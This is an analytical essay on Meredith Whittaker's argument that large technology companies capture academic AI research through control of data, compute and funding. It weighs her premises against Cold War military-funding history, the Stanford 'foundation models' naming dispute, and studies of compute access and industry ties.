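# Meredith Whittaker's "The Steep Cost of Capture" and Big Tech's influence on AI research

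## What the essay argues

*The Steep Cost of Capture* is a six-page essay by Meredith Whittaker about the hold large technology companies have over artificial intelligence (AI) research. It appeared in the November–December 2021 issue of *Interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Whittaker argues that a handful of companies own the data and computing power behind modern AI, and that universities have come to depend on these companies. The companies can therefore influence what the public learns about AI and the AI business.

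Whittaker had been an engineer at Google, where she led the Open Research Group. When the essay came out, she was a research professor at New York University and faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI that she had co-founded. She later became president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal.

### Academic and regulatory capture

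Capture occurs when people or institutions that should act independently come to serve the interests of an industry they depend on. Regulatory capture affects the public bodies that make or enforce an industry's rules, as when an aviation regulator starts to see safety the way airlines do. Academic capture affects university research, through funding, jobs, or access to data and computing power. Whittaker writes mostly about universities, but she thinks academic capture also weakens regulation, because lawmakers who want to control AI companies need independent experts to tell them what the companies' products do.

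People allege capture more easily than they demonstrate it. Carpenter and Moss (2013), introducing a collection of studies on regulatory capture, observe that people often blame it when markets or regulations disappoint. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes a case from American mine safety, where new laws tend to follow accidents that make the news. Critics take this as a sign that the industry dominates its regulator, but Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer examined the pattern and disputed that reading. The same caution applies to universities, where a professor who takes company money and speaks well of AI may be captured or may have thought well of AI all along.

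### The five premises

The argument runs as follows, with "compute" standing for the computing power that people use to train, run and study AI models.

1. The AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and compute, and not from fundamentally new techniques.
2. A few large technology companies hold both the data and the compute.
3. Researchers who want to work on this kind of AI therefore need the companies.
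4. This need shapes what researchers study and makes criticism of the companies costly.
5. Public programmes that rent the companies' infrastructure on behalf of researchers deepen the dependence.

Whittaker starts her history in 2012, with the image-recognition system AlexNet. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, she notes that by 2021 companies were sponsoring doctorates and had offices on campus, and Amazon and the US National Science Foundation were jointly funding a programme of research on fairness.

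Whittaker's fourth premise does not follow from dependence alone. Astronomers depend on a small number of very expensive telescopes without anyone worrying that this biases them. AI is different, on Whittaker's account, because the owners of the equipment sell the technology being studied and have a stake in the findings. Even so, the step combines two claims that could each be true without the other: that company money steers researchers towards some questions and away from others, and that companies punish critics.

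Whittaker is more careful when she writes about companies' influence over AI knowledge than about their treatment of critics. In the abstract, she writes that the companies are "startlingly well positioned to shape" what people know about AI, which describes an opportunity. But she says directly that the industry is increasing its efforts to silence and sideline critics. Readers sometimes overlook this difference. In a sympathetic summary, the blog post *The steep cost of capture* (2025), Akshay Shah writes that researchers praise language models and ostracise sceptics to please donors, which is a stronger claim about motives than the abstract makes.

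Whittaker also thinks companies can weaken criticism by paying for it. She says they fund and promote their "weakest critics", particularly AI ethics institutions that treat the companies' power as an abstract question of governance and the spread of AI as inevitable. Her other example is the "AI bias bounty", a prize for outsiders who find discriminatory behaviour in a company's software, which Microsoft and Twitter were turning to in 2021. She objects that a bounty presents discrimination as a bug, which makes engineers the judges of it and shuts out scholars who study race or political economy and cannot code. This kind of capture, in which companies select their critics, would be hard to detect from the outside, since the resulting work is sincere and may well be useful.

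The premise about public programmes is the least intuitive, because such programmes exist to free academics from the companies. Whittaker criticises the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that she describes as "populated by tech executives", for its call to "democratize" access to AI research. A national research cloud, the idea behind the later National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), needs computers. If the government rents them, public money flows to the companies that already dominate. Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported that she made the same point on Twitter that summer, saying that wider access could also increase the power of the few firms that act as gatekeepers.

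That seems right about the companies' revenue and market position, but it is less clear for individual researchers. A professor who gets computing time from a public agency no longer has to stay on good terms with a company's research office, even if the company owns the building where the computers are. Such a programme could enrich the companies while reducing their leverage over individual critics, depending on who decides which projects get time.

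Shah raises two objections to the earlier steps. The first is that not all the leading companies are old giants. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral also assembled the compute, data and staff to build leading models, without decades of proprietary data. He concedes that this does nothing to reduce researchers' dependence on industry, but it makes the story look less like a scheme by entrenched monopolists. The second objection draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. If so, discovering how far scale could go was an achievement, for which Whittaker gives too little credit.

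She still does not hold that view. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) dispute the assumption that larger systems are more valuable and more interesting in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. But the capture argument does not depend on her being right about this. If scale works as well as Sutton thinks, academics who want to study the best systems need the owners of the large computers even more.

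### What Whittaker asks for

Whittaker addresses her recommendations mainly to academics and technology workers. She wants scholars, advocates and policymakers who produce or rely on criticism of the industry to "confront and name" capture openly. For researchers, this means examining, as part of their work, who pays for it, who controls the data and what compromises they made. She expects this to be uncomfortable, because university and company researchers are often colleagues and friends, and academic prestige is tied to those friendships. According to Shah's summary, she also urges academics and technology workers to criticise large language models more freely and to organise to protect one another from retaliation.

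These proposals address researchers' silence better than their dependence on tech companies. A scientist who discloses that her experiments ran on donated cloud credits still needs the credits next year. The month after the essay appeared, Biometric Update covered it alongside a different approach, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had just founded with $3.7 million from philanthropic foundations. That is enough to pay researchers who ask awkward questions, but it would not have covered the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which reportedly cost $12 million.

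### The Cold War parallel

Whittaker cites the US military as a precedent because it paid for much of American university science after 1945. One of her sources is a 1988 paper by Robert Krinsky on the militarisation of higher education. Krinsky also wrote about the subject that year in *Science and the Military*, an issue of the magazine Science for the People. He begins that article with a 1946 memorandum in which General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, asked for a peacetime version of the wartime partnership with scientists. Congress set up the Office of Naval Research that year, and by 1958 the Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's advanced projects agency all had bodies that could contract research out to universities. Between 1960 and 1986, the Defense Department committed about $20 billion (in 1987 dollars) to academic institutions.

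In the late 1980s, military contracts made up about 60% of research budgets at Johns Hopkins University and 85% at Georgia Tech, according to *Weapons Research Extracts A Toll On Academic Science*, an opinion piece in The Scientist by an opponent of universities' reliance on military funding.

Whittaker also cites *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), by the industrial engineer Seymour Melman. According to the New York Review of Books, the book argues that the United States contained a second political economy that was neither capitalist nor democratic. Its managers appealed to fear and patriotism every year to renew their claim on the nation's resources, and shared the proceeds among loyal suppliers.

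Whittaker draws on Brian Martin's encyclopedia entry *Science: Contemporary Censorship* (2001) to explain how such money could change science. Martin distinguishes stopping the message (secrecy, blocked publication), stopping the messenger (dismissal, harassment, lost grants) and setting research priorities. He thinks setting priorities has more effect than occasional censorship. Militaries have funded a vast amount of weapons research, but almost nobody has funded research on nonviolent defence, such as communication systems for boycotts and sit-ins. Martin writes that no censor had to forbid that research, because military funding had "captured so many researchers" and determined what counted as defence. He adds that scientists learn which subjects are bad for a career and avoid them, a form of self-censorship that leaves no trace. In a passage quoted in *Science policy and the Cold War*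 (2017), the historian Stuart Leslie describes something similar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where military money built excellent engineering programmes and the needs of the national security state shaped what they taught.

The examples of punishment come from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which its opponents called "Star Wars". According to Krinsky, SDI money for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars. Many scientists thought the shield could not work. By 1986 some 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers had signed a pledge to take no SDI money, along with 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. James Ionson, who ran SDI's university arm, told Charles in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that the suggestion he had founded the arm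 partly to win support on campus was "absolute garbage".

Whittaker cites a *Washington Post* report of May 1986 headlined "Official seeks like minds in 'Star Wars'". The official was very probably Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, whose remarks had caused an uproar that spring. *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* (Goodwin, 1986) reports that Hicks had told a Senate committee he did not want department money going to outspoken opponents of its aims, "even for basic research". He then told the journal *Science* that professors were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was "free not to give the money". He was most annoyed by computer scientists on Pentagon grants who doubted that anyone could write the software for the missile shield, a question they were best placed to judge.

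Senator William Proxmire called for Hicks's resignation. Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society, called the suggestion of a loyalty test chilling, given that the department controlled about three quarters of federal research and development that year. Hicks wrote to *Science* that the Pentagon applied no political "litmus tests" and that he had been giving a personal view. He soon announced that he would leave, though he had also just lost a bureaucratic fight over his job. Goodwin reports no grant that Hicks refused on these grounds, but the threat may still have deterred people from testing it.

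In the harsher 1992 case, the Army dismissed Aldric Saucier, a veteran Defense Department scientist who had complained of waste and mismanagement in SDI, on 14 February. The stated reason was "unacceptable performance", according to Deseret News' *Pentagon fires scientist who criticized waste, SDI*. The Bangor Daily News reported that the Army suspended the dismissal for review later that month, while a House subcommittee looked into his allegations. Whittaker cites an April *Washington Post* headline, "Army accuses SDI critic of falsifying credentials", which evidently refers to him. Martin proposes judging such disputes by whether the employer treated the critic as it treated others with the same record who had threatened nobody. The news reports don't give enough information to apply this test to Saucier. He was also a government employee, so his case is more like Google's dismissal of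 Gebru, who had co-led its AI ethics team, than like anything that happens to a professor with a grant.

The history supports Whittaker's claims about the steering of research better than her claims about the silencing of academics. The Strategic Defense Initiative cases amount to a threat against professors, which an official made and then withdrew under pressure, and the dismissal of an insider.

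The two periods are also alike in that a few funders with an interest in the results supplied much of what researchers needed, and universities sought the money. Krinsky points out that the Association of American Universities came up with the idea for a joint forum of Pentagon officials and university leaders. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of Pentagon calls for AI research proposals, describes this as "mutual enlistment": researchers adapt their projects to military aims, and their promises shape those aims in turn. The study also notes that the Pentagon has kept funding academic AI while attention has moved to the companies.

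The obvious weakness in the analogy is that a government funder answers to voters, while a company answers to shareholders. In 1970, amid campus protest against the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited Pentagon research to work with a specific military function. Defense Department commitments to universities fell 22% in a year and by 1975 were 48% below their 1969 level. Citizens have no comparable way to cut a company's research budget. In AI Now Institute's *Critics raise alarm over Big Tech's most powerful tools*, Whittaker says, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue." On this point, the difference strengthens her argument about the present, because corporate funding lacks a check that military funding had.

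But the amendment was a weaker check than it appears, because President Carter interpreted it so broadly that it excluded almost nothing. By 1986, Pentagon commitments to universities were 126% above their 1977 level. This is consistent with Melman's view that the military economy had escaped democratic control altogether.

Several companies compete in AI, so a researcher who offends one can in principle go to another, whereas Hicks's critics faced a single department. On the other hand, the Pentagon mostly gave money, which a university could spend on its own equipment, while a company that lends access to its models or data can withdraw that access.

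### The dispute over "foundation models"

Whittaker's most pointed example from her own time is the term "foundation model." In August 2021, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) opened a Center for Research on Foundation Models. Its researchers used the term for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Most of the prominent examples were large language models such as GPT-3. Critics, including Gebru, had attacked those models for bias, heavy use of resources, and concentrating power. Whittaker charged that Stanford had rebranded them, and told Emerging Tech Brew that the move was "an attempt at erasure" because someone who searches the web for "foundation model" will not find the history of Gebru's dismissal.

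In Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang explain why Stanford chose the term "foundation model". They write that "large language model" was too narrow, because the same approach was producing models of images, proteins and code, and that "pretrained model" suggested that everything important happened after the initial training. The centre's members considered many alternatives, including "pluripotent model", and held a tournament to choose. They wanted a word for something unfinished that other things rest on, and they avoided "foundational" because it would have implied that the models supplied the principles of AI. Bommasani and Liang add that a foundation can be shaky, and that the existing models were shaky foundations.

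Bommasani and Liang also grant part of Whittaker's point, acknowledging that the term "foundation model" could lessen or even erase the history and criticism attached to "large language model". They answer that the new term makes criticism more urgent, since a flaw in a foundation spreads to everything built on it, and that "large language model" should stay in use where it fits.

The technical case for a broader term is good, and the public exchange contains no evidence that a company helped choose it. But Whittaker's prediction about search results could come true even if no company intended it, and her deeper complaint was about framing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, expressed that complaint by asking whether "don't" was a possible answer at the centre's first workshop. Bommasani and Liang replied to this kind of criticism that the current path was not inevitable,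 and they called for power to be less centralised in the large companies. The centre they ran, however, studied how to build and use such models responsibly, which is roughly the approach Whittaker distrusts in AI ethics institutes.

The term "foundation models" caught on in government. Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* page records that by March 2024 Stanford scholars were responding to a US federal consultation on "dual use foundation models" with widely available weights, the trained parameters that allow others to run them. They urged officials to consider what additional risk such models pose. Officials were using the term to discuss risk, so it had hardly freed the technology from earlier criticism. Gebru and her colleagues had started from bias and from the power of the companies that build the models.

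## Does AI research depend on the companies' data and compute?

### AlexNet

Whittaker's history begins with AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs got five guesses to label the object in each photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with about 25% for the previous year's winner.

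Little about AlexNet's method was new. It was a convolutional network, a design that Yann LeCun had developed some 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits on cheques. A version LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. The Toronto team could train a network that large because they used graphics processors, which did the job hundreds of times faster than ordinary chips. They also had ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, of which the competition used 1.4 million. Whittaker's first premise fits AlexNet well, because more data and more compute revived an old technique.

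Whittaker's second premise, that a few large companies hold the data and the compute, doesn't fit AlexNet. The team used two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, and Nvidia had earlier refused to give Hinton a free one. Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet as a professor at Princeton, nearly ran out of research money finishing it. She did need a company's help to label the pictures. Hiring people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk cut the job from an estimated 18 years to two, but other academics could buy that service too. AlexNet is better evidence of why the companies invested in AI research than of any control they already had over it. Within months of the competition, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had set up.

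### Better methods or bigger computers?

Researchers have since tried to measure how much of AI's progress comes from better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

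At that rate, a result that took 10^25 operations would take 10^25/36, or about 2.8 × 10^23, two years later. Suppose a university owns 256 data-centre chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The original training run would occupy them for about three years, and the later one for about a month. A well-equipped university can therefore match the leading results of two years earlier.

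The university with 256 chips can't keep up with the current frontier. By the same estimates, better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year if compute stays fixed, while the frontier rises by 0.55. Even with all the newest methods, it would fall behind by a quarter of a unit a year, nearly half the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

All of this is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the annual factor, because their estimate of k varies a lot between model families. At 1, the university never catches up, and at 50 it needs about eleven hours. They had enough data on only three families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but it is an example of the dependence Whittaker describes.

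*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited most of the recent gains to growing compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a different account of his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities there in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

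If Kaplan is right, Whittaker's first premise describes the 2010s better than the 2020s. She could reply that much of what people call better methods is better data. Ho and colleagues' b includes data, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of methods. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

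Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. They also think new designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible. Their result favours Whittaker's emphasis on data but not her claim about who owns it, since every text collection in the experiment was public.

Together, the two factors come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, far short of sixfold. The studies measure different things, so the gap can't be used to estimate how much the companies keep secret. Still, public recipes on small computers seem to capture only part of the progress.

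### Finding new methods also takes compute

Researchers may still need the companies even if clever methods matter more than size. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a lab uses compute for far more than the final training run. It also needs compute to test ideas, most of which fail, to generate artificial data, and to run reinforcement learning.

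Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Some of this spending presumably goes to answering customers' queries rather than to research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, a university group with as many researchers as a company team but a hundredth of its compute would progress at about an eighth of the company team's speed. The exponents are rough, and the calculation leaves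 out what the group could learn from others' publications, but the handicap would be serious under most plausible values.

A graduate student who tests a good idea on a small computer could also see no benefit and drop it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to predict text moderately well, and 29 times less to predict it better. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help only in large training runs and have little benefit, or even do harm, at small scale.

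Companies also withhold details of how they build their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and only 4 with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that disclosing even the company's rough training compute had a competitive downside, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

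So dependence can continue even if premise 1 fails, and it may get worse. When the companies' advantage came from scale, everyone at least knew its source. If it now comes from methods that companies discover on their own machines and keep secret, even a university that acquired the machines would still lack the methods.

### The compute divide

The most direct test of premises 2 and 3 is to count who builds the models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a database of 650 notable models and examined those in the top quarter for training compute relative to others of their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built about 81% in 2022, and collaborations built most of the rest.

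The gap was widest for language and image-generation models. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, industry labs built 16 on their own and academics built one. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learns from protein sequences. Its makers had access to a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

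Besiroglu and colleagues also examined papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that teams with industry ties reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. However, the sample size is unclear. A figure caption gives 2,333 papers for the hardware comparison, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519, with usable compute estimates for 109 models.

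Among 94 papers that presented new models, all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time. The rate for all-industry teams, estimated from a fitted statistical model, was about 49%. The sample is small, but the later figures on training code show a difference in the same direction.

In about 1.2 million publications across 25 areas of machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic-only teams lost more ground in areas where abstracts mentioned compute more often. This correlation doesn't show that lack of compute drove academics out, and they offer other explanations for it. Large training runs need specialist engineers, whom doctoral programmes don't supply. Academics may also prefer questions that don't need large machines, and see little scientific interest in slightly improving the score of a familiar method.

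Besiroglu and colleagues point out that Chinese research organisations, with generous state funding and compute, built a notable share of the large models that came from outside industry. This suggests that money explains much of the American pattern, and that governments can change it.

The imbalance has since grown. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or 91.6%, academia produced one, and the two collaborated on five. The trend is clear enough, although these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the largest models and left out those that were notable merely for being widely used, which tend to come from companies.

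But training a notable model is only one kind of AI research. Someone who studies how hospitals use a diagnostic tool, or who proves a theorem about learning, may need no special hardware. The count supports Whittaker's third premise for research on the most capable systems, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research in general.

### New companies and open models

The figures for 2025 support Shah's point about newcomers. OpenAI released 19 notable models that year, more than Google's 12, without a search engine or social network to supply user data. This seriously weakens the view that the incumbents' data put them beyond challenge.

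It is less of a problem for her claim about compute. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud as it grew, and Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek looks like the best counterexample, because it reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. But DeepSeek notes in its technical report that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments, which is the work that the argument about discovery concerns.

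Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better counterexample to Whittaker's argument. Academics adopted them early. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers in 2019 that studied Google's BERT language model or its close relatives, and 65 in 2021. A researcher who has downloaded a model can examine how it works internally, retrain it for a new purpose and publish results that embarrass the company, and the company can't take back the downloaded copy. This removes much of the leverage a company has when it lends access.

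David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West replied to hopes of this kind in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They grant that openness can make systems more transparent and let others reuse and extend them. But they argue that openness alone doesn't change who holds power, since a downloaded model doesn't come with the computers, data and labour needed to build the next one. Companies also gain when outsiders build on their tools, because the improvements fit the companies' own products.

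This argument seems right about the market but weaker about criticism, which requires access to a model, not the ability to build its successor. Missing training data and restricted access to models are more serious limits for critics. Without the training data, researchers can often show that a model is biased but can't trace where the bias came from. They also can't download the leading closed models. In 2025, companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, a connection to the companies' own servers that they can monitor, change or cut off.

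The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has gone furthest in avoiding this dependence. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks and credits them to careful pruning and selection of the training data. The comparison covers only those benchmarks, and the institute is well funded, so its results may not carry over to a typical computer science department. Even so, researchers outside the big companies can evidently do a lot with far fewer resources if they choose their problem well.

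### The National AI Research Resource

Whittaker's fifth premise was in effect a prediction about NAIRR. Stanford HAI had been calling for a national research cloud since 2020. In a 2021 blueprint, its scholars argued that academics needed public computing to do research that companies had no commercial reason to do. They recommended that the government subsidise commercial cloud services at first while testing its own machines, which they expected to be cheaper in the long run for heavy use.

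Whittaker's institute, AI Now, and the research institute Data & Society objected that autumn in a joint response to the government. They expected NAIRR to run largely on the big companies' clouds and asked officials to look for other ways to support AI research.

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot that let researchers apply for time on supercomputers at national laboratories and universities, and for services that companies had donated. Nvidia contributed $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

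The critics were right that the companies would supply much of the hardware. Even publicly owned machines depend on industry for chips, and Nvidia's make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. But a chipmaker has no further say over how a university uses the processors it has bought. Donated credits are more worrying, since the donor can attach a topic, as OpenAI did, or decline to renew. Renting capacity at the market price would cost taxpayers more but give the companies less influence over individual researchers, so donated credits may be the worst option for independence.

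Besiroglu and colleagues favour public computing, but want it reserved for work that companies neglect, such as scrutinising large models or building tools for neglected tropical diseases. That is a sensible use of a very limited budget. The federal task force that designed NAIRR asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, an amount Anthropic would spend in about 24 days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

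## Does company money change what academics study and say?

Whittaker's fourth premise is that academics who depend on the companies' machines aren't free to study whatever they like, and that people who criticise the companies suffer for it. Counting who receives money isn't enough to test this, because company ties might leave research unchanged, move people towards certain topics, or change what they find. Most of the published figures only show that the ties exist.

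### How the money reaches researchers

Grants are the most familiar channel. Gilbert (2025) points out in *Capital and CHI* that Meta has run competitions for "research aligned with our mission". He thinks such calls may direct research, cultivate particular professors and their students, or win good publicity, and perhaps all three. Professors whose questions don't fit the mission probably won't apply, so the company doesn't have to turn critics down.

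Amazon worked with a public funder, the National Science Foundation, on a $20 million fairness programme. Whittaker worries that this gave the company a part in defining fairness. Even if Amazon had no say over individual proposals, a call for research on making AI fair is a poor fit for someone who thinks the police, for example, shouldn't use face recognition at all.

Companies also pay for doctorates, which brings them into contact with researchers early. Meta, for example, has given fellowships to doctoral students. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had won fellowships or other funding.

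A researcher with a dual affiliation holds both a university post and a company job. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, worked for Google while keeping his connection with the University of Toronto. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) describes one of his Google projects, a 2015 paper with collaborators on distillation, which makes a model smaller and reduces the computing power it needs while keeping most of its performance. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier, but Google's data and computers let Hinton's team extend it to large neural networks. Google wanted models that would run on phones, and other researchers have cited the paper more than 14,000 times. The company's interests and the field's coincided, so it is hard to tell which influenced the other.

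Other researchers leave the university altogether. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher, a start-up co-founder, $250 million over four years.

Companies also sponsor the conferences where academics present their work. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that at least two large technology companies had paid for the top tier of sponsorship at NeurIPS every year since 2015. Google sponsored each of the first three meetings of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. All but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a large technology company. The exception was about financial services and featured four heads of AI from big banks.

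### Counting the ties

Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to count professors' ties to the industry, using the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 technology companies. When they added doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the figure rose to 125 out of 148 (84%). Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 32 out of 33.

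These percentages are probably too high, because a single listed award was presumably enough to count a professor as company-funded, while ruling out company funding required a fairly complete CV. The funding of 118 professors remained unknown, and if none of them had company grants, the 52% would fall to 29%. About 58% of the professors with ethics papers had direct company funding, the same share as among AI professors in general, so the companies did not favour ethicists in particular.

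The same study found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with past or present ties to the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, describe this result as 59% of papers on the subject in top AI journals, which makes it sound much firmer than it is. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry but say they can't prove any intention to influence academics, because no lawsuit has forced the companies to release internal documents, as lawsuits did with tobacco. Their figures count ties and don't measure whether professors with ties reach different conclusions.

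In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined what researchers' work relied on rather than who funded it. They read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded the models, datasets and earlier results that each paper relied on. Eighty-seven used a pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. In each category, most of the 2022 sources that the papers relied on had an industry author, compared with only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive.

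The comparison with the archive exaggerates the gap, since 44 of the 100 sampled papers had an industry author. Companies evidently contribute to papers at the top conferences more often than to papers in the field as a whole. Still, the finding about models supports Whittaker's third premise, at least for language research. Aitken and colleagues say it doesn't prove capture. Proving that would require showing that academics would have asked different questions, or discussed their results differently, without the companies' models.

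Gnewuch and Ruas examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. The true share of company-funded papers is probably higher, because authors don't always report their funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta, although the company had at least a thousand beneficiaries.

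The insularity Gnewuch and Ruas found in company-funded research is slight, although their title includes the phrase "greater insularity". Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers 2% more often than papers with other kinds of funding did. The tendency to cite papers of the same kind was stronger among both publicly funded and unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

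Company-funded work gets more attention, but the study can't establish why. Some of it supplies tools, such as PyTorch, Meta's software library for machine learning. The paper that introduced PyTorch is cited very often because so many people use the library. None of this shows that company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit the companies.

### Do researchers change topics?

Yue comes closer to measuring influence because he compares the papers each researcher wrote with a university team and with a company team. His sample was 3,965 AI researchers with dual affiliations, who had written 77,847 papers. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Yue attributes most of this difference to companies attracting people who were already doing well. But even among papers by the same researcher, those with company involvement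 had 12% to 44% more citations, adjusted for field.

With their company teams, the researchers also worked more on engineering and language processing, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. This is the best evidence here that company involvement changes what researchers study. But someone with two teams may take the medical projects to the university and the language projects to the company, and end up with the same mixture of work as before.

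*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that several studies of the whole field found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies take part. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate researchers pay more attention to testing models before release than to problems, such as bias, that arise once people use them. Money may not have caused the narrowing, because deep learning worked much better than competing methods and academics would have crowded into it anyway.

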